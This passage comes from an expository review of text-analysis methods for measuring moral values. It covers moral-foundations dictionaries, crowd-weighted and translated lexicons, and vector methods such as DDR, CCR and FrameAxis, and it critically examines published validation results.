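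Adding up the percentages gives about 6,400 matches in the two sets of sermons. The 23 entries, or 8% of the dictionary, supplied roughly half of them, so a few common words can decide a study's result even when its dictionary contains hundreds.

Reinig and colleagues think the failure on convention speeches casts doubt on using the dictionary for texts with less moral storytelling than sermons. It's also possible that the speeches really were similar, since candidates who want the same undecided voters have reason to make the same appeals. We can't tell from the word counts which explanation is right. The sermon comparison was fairly small, and Frimer (2019), in *Do liberals and conservatives use different moral languages?*, later repeated it twice with greater statistical power.

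### What is on the lists

Publications disagree about the length of the original dictionary. Graham, Haidt and Nosek gave it as 295 words and stems. Matsuo, Sasahara and colleagues (2019), in *Development and validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary*, counted 324. Figures in a third paper explain the difference. Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, note that the dictionary also has a list for general morality, with 41 terms such as "good", "evil" and "wrong", and that 12 of these are also on a foundation's list:

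295 + 41 − 12 = 324

Wheeler and colleagues used 304 terms because they dropped 20 that belonged to more than one foundation. Two studies described as using the MFD may therefore have counted somewhat different words.

Just over half of the 324 entries are stems. Matsuo and colleagues found that these stems match 891 common English words, 58 of which they judged unrelated to morality.

Some of the whole words are also questionable. *Moral Framing and Ideological Bias of News* (Mokhberian, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2020) prints a selection of entries that includes the six below. The phrases are invented to show how each entry could mislead.

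| Entry | Counts towards | Phrase that would match |
|---|---|---|
| immigrant | loyalty (vice) | "an immigrant nurse" |
| individual | loyalty (vice) | "individual portions" |
| preference | fairness (vice) | "a preference for tea" |
| constant | fairness (virtue) | "constant rain" |
| class | authority (virtue) | "a yoga class" |
| gross | sanctity (vice) | "gross domestic product" |

"Immigrant" and "individual" are probably on the loyalty vice list because its makers were collecting opposites of belonging to a group. But being outside a group or on one's own is not betrayal. This matters most when the misleading word is the subject of the study. A newspaper that writes more about immigrants will score higher on the list, whether it praises them or attacks them.

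Researchers also assume that the words on one list all reflect the same concern. Wheeler and colleagues tested this by tracking the 304 terms in English-language books from 1900 to 2007. They first rescaled each term so that its peak year counted as 100, which stopped the most common words from dominating. Then they randomly split each list in half and checked whether the halves rose and fell together. The halves did so for care, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with reliabilities between 0.90 and 0.99. For fairness the correlation was −0.82, so when half of the words became more common, the other half tended to become rarer. Wheeler and colleagues note that the fairness list might still work for comparing texts from the same period, but they could not treat it as one historical trend.

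The other lists produced clear trends. Words for care and harm rose steeply after about 1980, authority words peaked in the late 1960s, and loyalty words became steadily more common throughout the century. These trends are harder to interpret. Most of the books came from university libraries, and the loyalty list includes "group" and words beginning with "communit", so part of the rise in loyalty words could come from the growth of the social sciences.

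### A longer list

Graham and Haidt also helped produce a second version, MFD 2.0, which used word vectors to find words similar to the ones already chosen. According to *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, the first version had about 32 words per category and the second has about 210, chosen to be typical of each moral concept. With ten categories, that comes to about 2,100 words. The makers recommend the new version over the old one, according to the documentation for quanteda.dictionaries' *data_dictionary_MFD* (2023).

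Provalis Research's *Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0 (Free)* describes a test of the new dictionary in which more than 1,000 people from 58 countries each wrote about 100 words on one of the ten virtues and vices. The researchers then used LIWC to check whether an essay contained more words from its own category than from the others. On average, the new lists did better than the old ones.

A longer list was bound to help with texts this short. About 2% of words in the sermons matched the original dictionary, and at that rate a 100-word essay would contain only two matches. The test was also easy, since people who have just read a question about loyalty are likely to use "loyal" or a similar word, while a journalist reporting on a strike may never do so. Because the new words resemble the old ones, the longer list also repeats any mistakes in the original.

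### Weights from a crowd

Weber's research group, which had rejected the idea of a single correct label, also objected to word lists written by experts, because a few psychologists judging isolated words may not choose the ones that readers respond to. The group therefore built the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD) from text that its crowd workers had highlighted in news articles.

Each worker looked for one randomly assigned foundation and highlighted any text that seemed to express it. The researchers then discarded highlights shorter than three words and all the work of people who had spent less than 45 minutes on the task. They also removed names, numbers and function words such as "the". For each remaining word and each foundation, they calculated:

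weight = times highlighted for the foundation / times seen by people looking for it

If people looking for care in texts highlighted the word "kill" 400 of the 500 times they saw it, its weight for care is 0.8. A word can have a substantial weight for several foundations, whereas the older dictionaries assign most words to only one. The researchers kept the 3,270 words that people had seen often enough to give a reasonably stable weight.

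Each word also has a sentiment score for each foundation, instead of a virtue or vice label. The program VADER rates the wording of every highlight from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), and a word's score is the average over the highlights in which it appeared. The score therefore depends on the text around the word, so "protect" could have a negative score if journalists mostly used it in stories about people in danger.

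To score a text, the program looks up its words and averages their values. Here is the earlier sentence again, with made-up weights and assuming that "new" is not in the dictionary:

| Word | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Care sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| law | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.06 | −0.20 |
| protect | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| families | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.05 |
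| **Average** | **0.21** | **0.17** | **0.14** | **0.20** | **0.09** | **−0.05** |

No foundation scores zero, because almost any word appears in a passage that someone highlighted. The care score of 0.21 means little unless it is compared with scores for other texts. The word "not" still has no effect on the scores.

The averages cover only the words in the dictionary, unlike the percentages in the original method. Adding 50 neutral words to the sentence would lower its MFD score for care from 14.3% to 1.8% but leave its eMFD score at 0.21. An eMFD score describes the kind of moral language the matching words suggest, so a text with one such word can score as high as a text with fifty. Measuring how much moral language a text contains requires a separate count of matches.

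The program has a second mode that analyses the grammar of each sentence and records whether a named person or country is the agent or the target of a moral word. In "The United States condemned North Korea", the United States is the agent and North Korea the target. In the group's news articles, the most common moral words with Donald Trump as agent were "promised", "vowed", "threatened" and "pledged". Words with Trump as target included "support", "criticized" and "accused". This mode does not identify whether the journalist shares the judgement in the sentence.

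### Testing the extended dictionary

The group tested the eMFD on 1,985 news articles that the crowd had not seen. In one comparison of three outlets, Breitbart, which they class as far-right, scored higher on loyalty and authority. The left-wing Huffington Post scored higher on care and fairness, and the *New York Times* was more balanced. The MFD and MFD 2.0 gave similar patterns with smaller gaps.

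The group treated the larger gaps between outlets as evidence in favour of the eMFD. Reinig and colleagues reply that a dictionary can separate outlets more sharply without measuring moral foundations more accurately. Nobody had independently established how much the three outlets' moral language differs, so the true gap could be closer to the one the older dictionaries found. Outlets also choose different stories, and a site that covers more crime and border policing will use different words even if its moral outlook is the same.

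A second test compared the scores with the topics of the articles. Care scores were higher in articles about killing (a correlation of 0.36), and fairness scores were higher in articles about legislation (0.33). Both correlations are in the expected direction, but they partly reflect overlap between two sets of keywords, because the automatic system that assigned the topics also relies heavily on keywords.

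The last test used an outcome outside the text, the number of times Facebook users had shared each article. The group reasoned that moral language makes people share things. They left out articles with no shares and the most-shared tenth, then tried to predict the share counts of the rest from each dictionary's scores.

| Dictionary | Variation in sharing explained |
|---|---|
| eMFD | 2.9% |
| MFD | 0.8% |
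| MFD 2.0 | 0.7% |

The eMFD explained about four times as much of the variation as the older dictionaries, but still only 3%. Its sanctity score was an especially strong predictor. The researchers found that many of the words with high sanctity weights concerned sexual violence, racism and exploitation. People may well share articles about such things out of moral outrage, but most readers would see racism and exploitation as matters of fairness or care. The eMFD may therefore have predicted better because many words on its sanctity list were not about sanctity.

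The eMFD is also limited by its source articles, which all came from ten news outlets over about three months around the 2016 US presidential election. The group excluded any article without at least one word from the original MFD, so the crowd never saw moral writing that used none of the experts' words. A dictionary made by ordinary readers might have added most for that kind of writing.

### Dictionaries for other theories

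There are fewer dictionaries for Schwartz's values. Anat Bardi and colleagues published an early value lexicon in 2008. More recently, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues built the Personal Values Dictionary from Schwartz's theory (*Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, 2020). They wanted to study values in large collections of everyday writing, such as social media posts, where researchers can't ask every writer to fill in a questionnaire.

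Ponizovskiy and colleagues rightly describe the tool as measuring references to values, since a reference doesn't show that the writer holds the value. Someone who often writes about money may be greedy, but may also be poor or work as an accountant. Many of Schwartz's goals are also described with ordinary words. Words such as "sacred" and "betray" are moral in most contexts, but "power", "success" and "security" also occur in "power station", "a success rate of 40%" and "security update". Neighbouring values in Schwartz's circular structure also share vocabulary. "Obedient" could plausibly go on the list for conformity or the one for tradition, and a program that counts words cannot determine which value it refers to in a particular sentence.

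Another dictionary is based on Morality as Cooperation, a theory that moral rules are solutions to problems of living and working together, and that there are as many types of morality as there are types of cooperation. It names seven: family values, group loyalty, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property rights. Earlier work by hand had found most of these in most of the 60 societies studied, and researchers then made a first word list for use with LIWC. In Moral Foundations Theory, helping one's family and standing by one's country can both fall under loyalty. Morality as Cooperation has separate categories for these, and for courage and respect for property.

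Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025), in *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, applied the eMFD's method to this theory, using crowd workers on the same highlighting platform. They compared the eMACD with earlier dictionaries in ten analyses of news, journal entries, presidential speeches, social media and films, and it did better in most of them. Researchers usually report that their new tool beats older ones, but this result is somewhat more credible because two members of the team had also helped develop the eMFD. Testing on varied texts is also an improvement on testing with news alone. It's harder to tell whether the new theory explains the better results, because comparing finished dictionaries doesn't show whether one predicts better because of its categories or its words.

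### How word counts fail

A dictionary can count words that don't express the value, and it can also miss passages that do. The legislator's tweet about improving Medicare and putting patients first, for example, scores zero for care because it contains none of the original MFD's care words. "Medicare" doesn't count because a match has to start at the beginning of a word. *Constructing Vec-tionaries to Extract Message Features from Texts* (2023), which proposes a method based on word vectors, criticizes dictionaries in general for carrying information only about their own limited vocabulary.

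Adding words to a value dictionary reduces missed references to values but tends to increase false matches. Graham and Haidt deleted "just" from their dictionary, which stopped it from counting "just a minute" but also made it miss "a just society". No version of the list can handle both phrases correctly, because the meaning of "just" depends on the surrounding words.

Dictionary counts also ignore negation, as the sentence about the new law shows. A program could look for "not" shortly before a matching word, but people can reject a value in many other ways, as did the Unitarian preacher who warned against listening to any authority. Quotation causes a similar problem. When a journalist reports that a minister called protesters "traitors", the word adds to the count for loyalty, but the count doesn't show whether the word is the minister's or the journalist's. Reinig and colleagues consider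 this inability to identify who holds a value a crucial weakness of the whole approach.

Such errors cancel out in a large collection, as some researchers hope, if they are equally common in the groups under comparison. If "class" means a yoga class in 30% of its uses in each of two newspapers, the comparison between the papers is still fair. But in the sermons, the errors differed between groups. Baptists and Unitarians used "war" for different things, and Unitarians were more likely to use loyalty words to argue against loyalty. Adding a thousand more sermons would have made the misleading loyalty result more precise without correcting it.

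Dictionary scores are also unreliable for short texts. Suppose authority words make up 0.46% of the words in tweets, as they do in the Unitarian sermons. A 25-word tweet would then have about an 89% chance of containing none and scoring zero. A single authority word would raise its score to 4%, almost nine times the sermons' average. We can learn little about the tweet from either score. The eMFD's developers advise caution with tweets and headlines for this reason. Researchers who only need to compare groups or periods can combine many short texts before counting, but they then have no score for each text.

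### Translated dictionaries

Translating a word list changes what it measures, because words in two languages rarely cover the same range of meanings. To make the Japanese version of the MFD, Matsuo and colleagues collected possible translations from an online dictionary, kept those that were common in two large collections of Japanese text, and checked that each could be translated back. One of the resulting words, the verb *mamoru*, can mean "protect", "guard" or "defend", but also "obey". In the English version, "obey" counts towards authority and the other three count towards care. Three native speakers decided that the central meaning of *mamoru* was protection and assigned it to care, so a Japanese sentence about obeying rules can raise the score for care.

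The number of words per category also changed. The finished dictionary has 129 words for the virtue side of authority and 98 for loyalty, but only 51 for care and 42 for fairness. Matsuo and colleagues suggest that this reflects the importance of hierarchy and group harmony in Japan. The translation procedure could also have caused some of the imbalance, since an English word with many Japanese equivalents adds many entries. Because longer lists get more matches, the researchers divided each count by the length of the list as well as the length of the text when they tested the dictionary.

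For the test, 386 Japanese participants described situations that upheld or violated each foundation. Descriptions of each foundation contained more words for that foundation than for any other. However, participants had first read explanations of the foundations, which may have suggested some of the vocabulary. The dictionary did much worse at reflecting differences between people. The number of matching words that participants wrote was related to their questionnaire scores only for care (a correlation of 0.12) and fairness (0.11). Their total word count was more closely related to the scores for all five foundations.

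Reinig and colleagues found five non-English studies that used dictionaries, typically translated from English without proper validation in the new language. They single out a Chinese version as an exception. Its developers translated MFD 2.0, added more than 1,200 Chinese words related to morality, had experts assign the entries to foundations, and tested the result on over 2,200 texts written by crowd workers. They also proposed categories that the English lists don't have, including diligence, waste and modesty. This seems better than translation alone, which can only find words in the new language for ideas that American psychologists had already listed.

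### Why researchers still use them

Dictionaries are still used partly because they need no training data or special hardware and can score millions of texts quickly. The GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage, has added the eMFD to its automatic scoring system. Users get a count of moral words for each article without running any software themselves, and can divide it by the article's length.

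Dictionaries also work when researchers can't obtain the texts. Wheeler and colleagues had only yearly word frequencies from Google's collection of books, so they couldn't have used a classifier that reads whole sentences. A dictionary also always gives the same text the same score, so other researchers can repeat an analysis exactly years later if they know which version of the dictionary it used.

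The best argument for dictionaries is that anyone can trace a score to the words that produced it. LIWC didn't report counts for individual words at the time of the sermon study, so the researchers used an additional program by Mark Berry, which the theory's website still lists under *Other Materials*, to find the 23 entries behind the differences. They could then read those entries in context. Similarly, if two newspapers differ on loyalty, a researcher can list the entries that account for most of the gap, read 50 uses of each, and remove "immigrant" if it turns out to be responsible. A neural network may make fewer mistakes, but it is much harder to find out which words caused them.

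The lists are also useful for building other methods. Mokhberian and colleagues used the MFD's virtue and vice words to define the two ends of an axis among word vectors, so that words missing from the dictionary could contribute to a text's score too.

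## Scoring texts by word vectors, including FrameAxis

Methods based on word vectors can score a text on words that are similar to the ones on a list, even if they aren't on it. Like dictionaries, they need no labelled texts, so a researcher can choose some words, download ready-made vectors and score a collection the same day.

### Averaging seed words

Garten, Hoover and colleagues (2018), in *Dictionaries and distributions*, introduced one of the simplest of these methods, Distributed Dictionary Representations (DDR). It starts from a few seed words for a concept, such as "kindness" and "compassion" for care. *Surveying the Dead Minds* (2024), which adapts vector methods to classical Chinese, sets out the steps:

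1. Experts choose a short list of seed words.
2. The program looks up the vector of each seed word.
3. It averages these vectors to get one vector for the concept.
4. It averages the vectors of all the words in the text.
5. It takes the cosine of the angle between the two averages.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The figures here are made up.

| | First number | Second number |
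|---|---|---|
| kindness | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| compassion | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| **Care (average of the two seeds)** | **0.8** | **0.4** |
| "nurses comforted patients" (average) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "lorries delivered gravel" (average) | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The cosine is the sum of the products of matching numbers, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For the sentence about nurses, it is (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.894 × 0.721) = 0.99, and for the one about lorries it is 0.14. Neither sentence contains a seed word, so both would score zero in a word count.

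The main advantage of DDR over exact matching is that the word list can be short. Garten and colleagues argue that whoever writes the list can include only the words that clearly belong, because word vectors let the method score related words that aren't listed.

DDR gives every text a score, even one with no moral content, so its scores, like those of the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, are useful only for comparing texts. Because DDR averages word vectors, a single sentence about cruelty hardly changes the result for a long article. "Kind" and "cruel" also occur in similar contexts, so their vectors tend to be similar, and a text about cruelty can score high on care. This does not matter if a study merges the two poles of a foundation, but a researcher who wants to separate them needs another method.

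Hoover and colleagues used DDR to pick the tweets for their corpus. Researchers still use it for other concepts. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) used it to score accounts of the COVID-19 pandemic for nostalgia, threat and three other themes, to see how closely language models that imitate particular people match human writing.

### Comparing texts with questionnaire items

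Contextualized Construct Representations (CCR) use the items of a psychological questionnaire in place of seed words. The researcher picks a questionnaire that psychologists have already validated, and a transformer turns each item and each text into a single vector. Transformers for this purpose, such as Sentence-BERT, have had extra training to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. The score is the average cosine between the text and the items:

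score = (cosine with item 1 + cosine with item 2 + … + cosine with item k) / k

A care scale might have two items, "I feel for people who are in pain" and "Nobody should hurt a defenceless animal". If a post about a hospital had cosine similarities of 0.46 and 0.22 with them, its care score would be the average, 0.34.

*The seven virtues of Samurai*, which used CCR to measure moral concerns in texts, gives two reasons for preferring it to DDR. DDR's results can depend on which seed words the researcher chooses, and the seeds' vectors don't reflect context. CCR instead uses questionnaire items, which are whole sentences that psychologists have tested on people, and a transformer that represents each word in context.

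CCR can also be used without living respondents. *From prediction to measurement* mentions historical records and large social media collections as cases where researchers cannot use rating scales. *Surveying the Dead Minds* developed its version of CCR for historical records.

But a text can be similar to an item without agreeing with it. "Children should respect authority" and "Children should stop respecting authority" have nearly the same subject and vocabulary, and a sentence vector may reflect those more than the difference in opinion. A high CCR score for authority is therefore better evidence that a text discusses authority than that it favours it.

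The wording of the items can also create patterns in the scores. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026), a study of psychological symptoms, points out that similarly worded items match the same speech whatever the speaker feels. Its example is a depression questionnaire and a trauma questionnaire with nearly identical items about sleep. If two items had exactly the same vector, their scores would be equal for every text, so they would correlate perfectly even if depression and trauma were unrelated. Likewise, if items for conformity and for tradition both mention obeying, the scores for those two values will rise and fall together partly because of the shared wording.

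Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, found that the items' vectors already contain much of Schwartz's theory. After processing the vectors with a method called SQuID, they could reproduce the structure of values found in people's ratings on a Schwartz questionnaire, without using any ratings. This is encouraging for the use of vectors, but it makes finding Schwartz's circle in the CCR scores of a million posts weaker evidence, because the circle may come from the structure of the questionnaire's sentences. Vectors also seldom produce negative correlations between values, a known problem that the researchers had to address with SQuID. Plain CCR scores for opposed values such as self-direction and conformity may therefore fail to show the opposition.

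Teitelbaum and Simchon (2025), in *Neural text embeddings in psychological research*, suggest that plain word vectors may carry over better between genres than sentence vectors, which take context into account. One likely reason is that sentence vectors reflect a text's form as well as its content. Questionnaire items are often short first-person statements, so a diary entry could be more similar to them than a news report with the same moral content.

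### From similarity to an axis

DDR and CCR measure how close a text is to one concept, while a semantic axis compares two opposed concepts. In GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, "immigrant" has a cosine of 0.463 with "illegal" and 0.362 with "legal". Both are fairly high, presumably because "legal" and "illegal" are common in writing about immigration. An axis keeps only the difference between its two poles, so "immigrant" falls slightly towards "illegal".

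Jisun An, Haewoon Kwak and Yong-Yeol Ahn introduced this approach in 2018 under the name SemAxis. They used it to study single words in different communities, such as "soft", which can be an insult in sport and a compliment for a toy. By training a separate set of vectors on each community's writing, a researcher can compare where the word falls between "bad" and "good" in each community.

Kwak, An and colleagues (2020) extended the idea from words to texts in *FrameAxis* to study framing, which means emphasising one aspect of an issue over others. A report on poverty, for example, might dwell on hard work or on failed policies. FrameAxis turns each pair of opposites into an axis and calculates two scores for a text. Bias shows which pole the text leans towards and does not imply prejudice. Intensity shows how strongly the text uses the axis, regardless of pole.

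Researchers can use the method without a theory of which axes matter. Kwak and colleagues took 1,828 pairs of opposite adjectives from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of word relations, and kept the 1,621 pairs with vectors in GloVe. Researchers who have a theory can choose a few axes instead.

### How FrameAxis calculates its scores

The axis is the vector of one pole minus the vector of the other:

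axis = v(positive pole) − v(negative pole)

Each word in the text then gets a score c(w), the cosine between its own vector and the axis:

c(w) = (v(w) · axis) / (length of v(w) × length of axis)

A word near the positive pole has a positive score and a word near the negative pole a negative one. Bias is the average of these scores, with each word counted as often as it occurs. If n(w) is the number of times word w occurs in the text, then:

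B = Σ n(w) c(w) / Σ n(w)

Intensity is the average squared distance of the scores from a baseline B₀, which is the bias of the whole collection of texts:

I = Σ n(w) (c(w) − B₀)² / Σ n(w)

Three texts of three words each show how the scores differ. The baseline is 0.

| Text | Word scores | Bias | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both poles | +0.5, −0.5, 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Uses neither pole | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
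| Uses one pole | +0.5, +0.5, 0 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

The first text has a bias of (0.5 − 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0 and an intensity of (0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 3 = 0.167. It has the same bias as the second text, which has nothing to do with the axis, and the same intensity as the third, so both scores are needed to distinguish it from the other two. Someone who studies care and harm in war reporting would need both, since an article about rescuers at a bombed hospital might use many words near each pole.

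The two scores are not fully independent. The intensity formula is equivalent to

I = variance of the word scores within the text + (B − B₀)²

so a text whose bias is far from the baseline automatically gains some intensity. The baseline matters in another way. If the collection as a whole leans slightly positive, with B₀ = 0.1, a word at −0.5 adds 0.36 to the sum and a word at +0.5 adds only 0.16. Words from the less usual pole then raise intensity more.

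Intensity also counts only words that are closer to one end of an axis than the other. "Court" is probably close to both "legal" and "illegal", so its score on that axis could be near zero, like that of "gravel". A text that often mentions courts and statutes can therefore have low intensity on the legal–illegal axis even though it is entirely about the law.

### Checking a score against chance

Bias and intensity have no natural scale, so Kwak and colleagues compare each score with what random text from the same collection would produce. To test whether conservative headlines lean towards "illegal", a researcher would:

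1. calculate the bias of the conservative headlines;
2. draw a random sample of the same size from all the headlines and calculate its bias;
3. repeat the draw until there are 1,000 samples;
4. call the bias significant if it falls among the most extreme 5% of the random results, counting both ends;
5. subtract the average bias of the samples from the observed bias, which gives the effect size.

The same steps work for intensity. This bootstrap test can show whether a group of texts differs from the collection it came from, but not whether the axis measures what its name suggests. If the vectors place a common word wrongly, the difference can still be significant.

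Testing many axes also produces false positives. With 1,621 axes, about 81 would pass a 5% test even if the chosen texts were a random draw. Kwak and colleagues reduce this risk by ranking the significant axes by effect size and interpreting the top ones.

### What FrameAxis found in reviews and headlines

Kwak and colleagues first tried the method on restaurant reviews, where the right answers are fairly obvious. People had already sorted the reviews into positive and negative comments on food, service, price and ambience. The axes with the highest intensity included savory–unsavory for food, hospitable–inhospitable for service and cheap–expensive for price. The bad–good axis separated positive from negative reviews better than almost any other, with an average rank of 1.5 out of 1,621, while irreligious–religious ranked about 1,299th.

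Crowd workers then chose between the top ten axes for a group of reviews and ten random ones. They preferred the top axes 87.5% of the time for bias and 75% for intensity, where guessing would give 50%. The test was easy, since many random axes have no connection with restaurants. Some errors occurred because workers liked general pairs, such as positive–negative, that appeared in the random set.

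As with a dictionary, a researcher can trace a FrameAxis score back to words. Each word's contribution to bias is its score multiplied by its share of the text. "Delicious" occurred 80 times in positive food reviews and three times in the others, and it moved the positive reviews strongly towards "savory". The ten words that moved the score most did not include "savory" or "unsavory", so a list of only those two words would have missed all ten.

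The political test used 50,073 headlines from 572 liberal and conservative outlets. On immigration, conservative outlets leaned more towards "illegal" and used the legal–illegal axis more intensively. The axis picks up whether a headline talks about legality or illegality, but not which side it takes on immigration. The headline closest to "illegal", the *Wall Street Journal*'s "U.S. to Stop Deporting Some Illegal Immigrants", reports a more lenient policy. The one closest to "legal", from the conservative *National Review*, defended Donald Trump's immigration order as legal.

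Kwak and colleagues found that outlets' headlines about the two parties leaned towards "good" and "rational" for the party on their own side. Intensity was higher when outlets stressed the negative poles, "bad" and "irrational". This may be a real feature of political news. It could also come partly from the baseline, because negative words would count for more if headlines in general leaned positive.

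Kwak and colleagues thought that the four axes most relevant to abortion captured the main dimensions of the debate. Liberal and conservative outlets did not differ significantly on any of the four, so an axis that is relevant to a topic may still not separate two groups.

### Moral axes from a dictionary

The 1,621 general axes have no special connection with any theory of values. Mokhberian and colleagues built one axis for each moral foundation from the virtue and vice words of the Moral Foundations Dictionary:

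moral axis = average vector of the virtue words − average vector of the vice words

For care, the program averages the vectors of words such as "compassion" and "protect", then subtracts the average for words such as "cruelty" and "kill". One odd word affects the axis less when it is built from whole lists instead of single adjectives. A sixth axis uses the dictionary's list for general morality. The formulas for bias and intensity stay the same, and each text gets both scores on all six axes, for a total of 12 numbers.

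These numbers have no cut-off for deciding whether a foundation is present. To make that decision, Mokhberian and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression for each foundation on the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. A logistic regression multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. They trained each one on three quarters of the tweets and tested it on the rest, repeating this with different random splits.

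For comparison, Mokhberian and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on vectors from BERT, an early and influential transformer, without fine-tuning it for the task. BERT gave 768 numbers per tweet. The average F1 was 0.773 with the FrameAxis scores and 0.775 with BERT's vectors, against a baseline of 0.705. The researchers call it remarkable that so few FrameAxis scores worked about as well as BERT's 768 numbers.

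### Why those F1 scores are so high

The F1 of 0.907 for purity is suspiciously high, because purity is rare and trained students barely agreed on it. The published F1 scores are evidently averages of separate scores for tweets with the label and tweets without it, weighted by the number of tweets in each group. Recall equals accuracy in every row of the results, which happens when recall is averaged this way. For a rare label, a weighted F1 mostly reflects how well the classifier recognises tweets that don't have the label.

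The baseline shows how rare the labels were. It guesses "present" at random, as often as the label occurs in the training tweets. If a share p of the tweets has the label, a guess is right with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

For purity this is 0.879, which makes p about 6.5%. A program that always answered "absent" would then be right for 93.5% of tweets. Its F1 would be 0.967 for the tweets without the label and 0 for those with it, so its weighted F1 would be:

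0.935 × 0.967 + 0.065 × 0 = 0.904

The same calculation for the other labels gives the second column of figures below. The remaining columns are from Mokhberian and colleagues.

| Label | Random baseline | Always "absent" | FrameAxis scores | BERT vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.613 | 0.626 | 0.666 | 0.734 |
| Fairness | 0.655 | 0.681 | 0.743 | 0.681 |
| Loyalty | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.816 |
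| Authority | 0.778 | 0.812 | 0.851 | 0.817 |
| Purity | 0.879 | 0.904 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| General morality | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.655 | 0.694 |
| **Average** | **0.705** | **0.718** | **0.773** | **0.775** |

For loyalty, neither classifier beat a program that never labels a tweet as loyalty. For purity, both beat the equivalent program by less than 0.005. The published precision, recall and F1 imply that the FrameAxis classifier found only about 16% of the fairness tweets and 4% of the purity tweets. With a lower threshold, it would have found more but also produced more false alarms.

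The tie with BERT is also less impressive than it looks, because the classifier that used BERT's vectors did no better than always answering "absent" for fairness and loyalty, and hardly better for authority. The FrameAxis scores seem to contain some information about fairness, authority and general morality, but they were less useful than BERT's vectors for detecting care.

Mokhberian and colleagues also say that both approaches beat the earlier results of Hoover and colleagues, which they give as F1 scores below 0.5. But Hoover and colleagues used a stricter measure, calculating F1 only for tweets that have the label. On the whole corpus, a classifier using DDR scores as input reached 0.62 for fairness and 0.24 for purity. Mokhberian and colleagues' 0.907 for purity is a weighted F1, so comparing it with the unweighted 0.24 doesn't show which method is better at finding purity.

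The published table also has a smaller error. The BERT half lists the baseline F1 as 0.527 for purity and 0.879 for general morality, and the FrameAxis half reverses the two figures. The baseline only guesses, so it can't depend on which vectors the classifier uses, and one half must be wrong. A purity baseline of 0.527 would mean that about 38% of tweets expressed purity or degradation. The share is below 9% in Hoover and colleagues' counts, so the FrameAxis half is right. The swap doesn't affect the averages, but it makes BERT's result for purity look like a very large improvement and its result for general morality look worse than guessing.

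The corpus may also favour vector methods, because Hoover and colleagues had used DDR to select its tweets.

### Predicting which side a headline came from

In a second experiment, Mokhberian and colleagues used moral scores to predict whether a headline came from a liberal or a conservative outlet. They had 3,242 headlines about immigration and 29,345 about elections. One set of inputs was the FrameAxis scores, and another was the probabilities from the BERT classifier they had trained on tweets.

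| Input | F1, immigration | F1, elections |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from the tweet classifier | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| FrameAxis scores | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Guessing would score about 0.50. The two classes here are about the same size, so the averaging does not inflate the results. FrameAxis did better than the trained classifier, and combining the two barely improved on FrameAxis alone. The classifier may have done worse because it was trained on tweets and tested on headlines, whereas FrameAxis used no training tweets.

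The result shows that the 12 scores contain information about an outlet's politics, but that information need not be moral. The dictionary lists "illegal" as a vice word for authority, and "immigrant" and "foreign" as vice words for loyalty. Kwak and colleagues found that conservative outlets use "illegal" much more often in headlines about immigration. A classifier could therefore recognise those outlets by a phrase they use often, which would be scored as subversion and betrayal. The headlines also came from at most 14 outlets, so differences in house style could have helped the classifier.

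The weights in the logistic regression are difficult to reconcile with questionnaire results. American conservatives usually score higher on purity, but liberal outlets used the purity axis more intensively, leaning towards its vice pole. Conservative outlets used the care axis more, especially in election news, and leaned towards harm. Liberal outlets also used the authority axis more in election news. Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge that the authority result goes against the consensus, yet conclude that their findings support the known links between politics and moral foundations. The purity result fits their narrower claim that the two sides differ on that foundation, but the difference is in the opposite direction from usual.

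One possible explanation is, again, that outlets cover different events, which could affect the scores because the vice words for purity include "disease" and "dirt", and those for care include "attack" and "kill". Another explanation is that each weight describes a score's effect with the other 11 held constant. Since the moral axes overlap, a weight can be negative even for a foundation that an outlet's side uses more.

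### Other ways to build the axis

Later researchers kept the moral axis but built it differently. Priniski (2021) applied FrameAxis to tweets, using weights from the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary so that some words count more than others.

*Constructing Vec-tionaries to Extract Message Features from Texts* finds each axis with an optimisation algorithm instead of subtracting one average from another. It also adds measures of valence and ambivalence to its basic moral scores. The ambivalence measure partly overlaps with FrameAxis's distinction between a text that uses both poles and one that uses neither.

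### Where an axis can mislead

Some words that should be neutral lean towards one pole. In GloVe, "food" has a cosine of 0.43 with "savory" but only 0.16 with "unsavory". Nearly every review of a meal contains "food", so each use of the word would shift even complaints about the cooking towards "savory". Kwak and colleagues removed the topic word from each group of reviews before scoring them, and removed the names of issues, such as "immigration" and "abortion", from the headlines.

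This fix works only for words the researcher thinks to check. GloVe places "immigrant" closer to "illegal" than to "legal" because of the text it was trained on, so a newspaper can seem to stress illegality just by covering immigrants. Kwak and colleagues suggest calculating the scores, listing the words that moved them most, removing any that reflect a stereotype, and repeating until none are left. Deciding which words to remove requires judgement. Removing "immigrant" from the legal–illegal axis seems right, but "amnesty" also moved the scores of conservative headlines, and its use may be the framing a researcher wants to measure.

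Any method that averages separate word vectors discards word order and can score negated phrases wrongly. Kwak and colleagues found that the review "There was no ambience" leaned towards "beautiful" on the beautiful–ugly axis. Mokhberian and colleagues give "This is not fair" as a sentence that would count towards fairness. Negation matters less for intensity, because a complaint about unfairness is as relevant to the fairness axis as praise for fairness.

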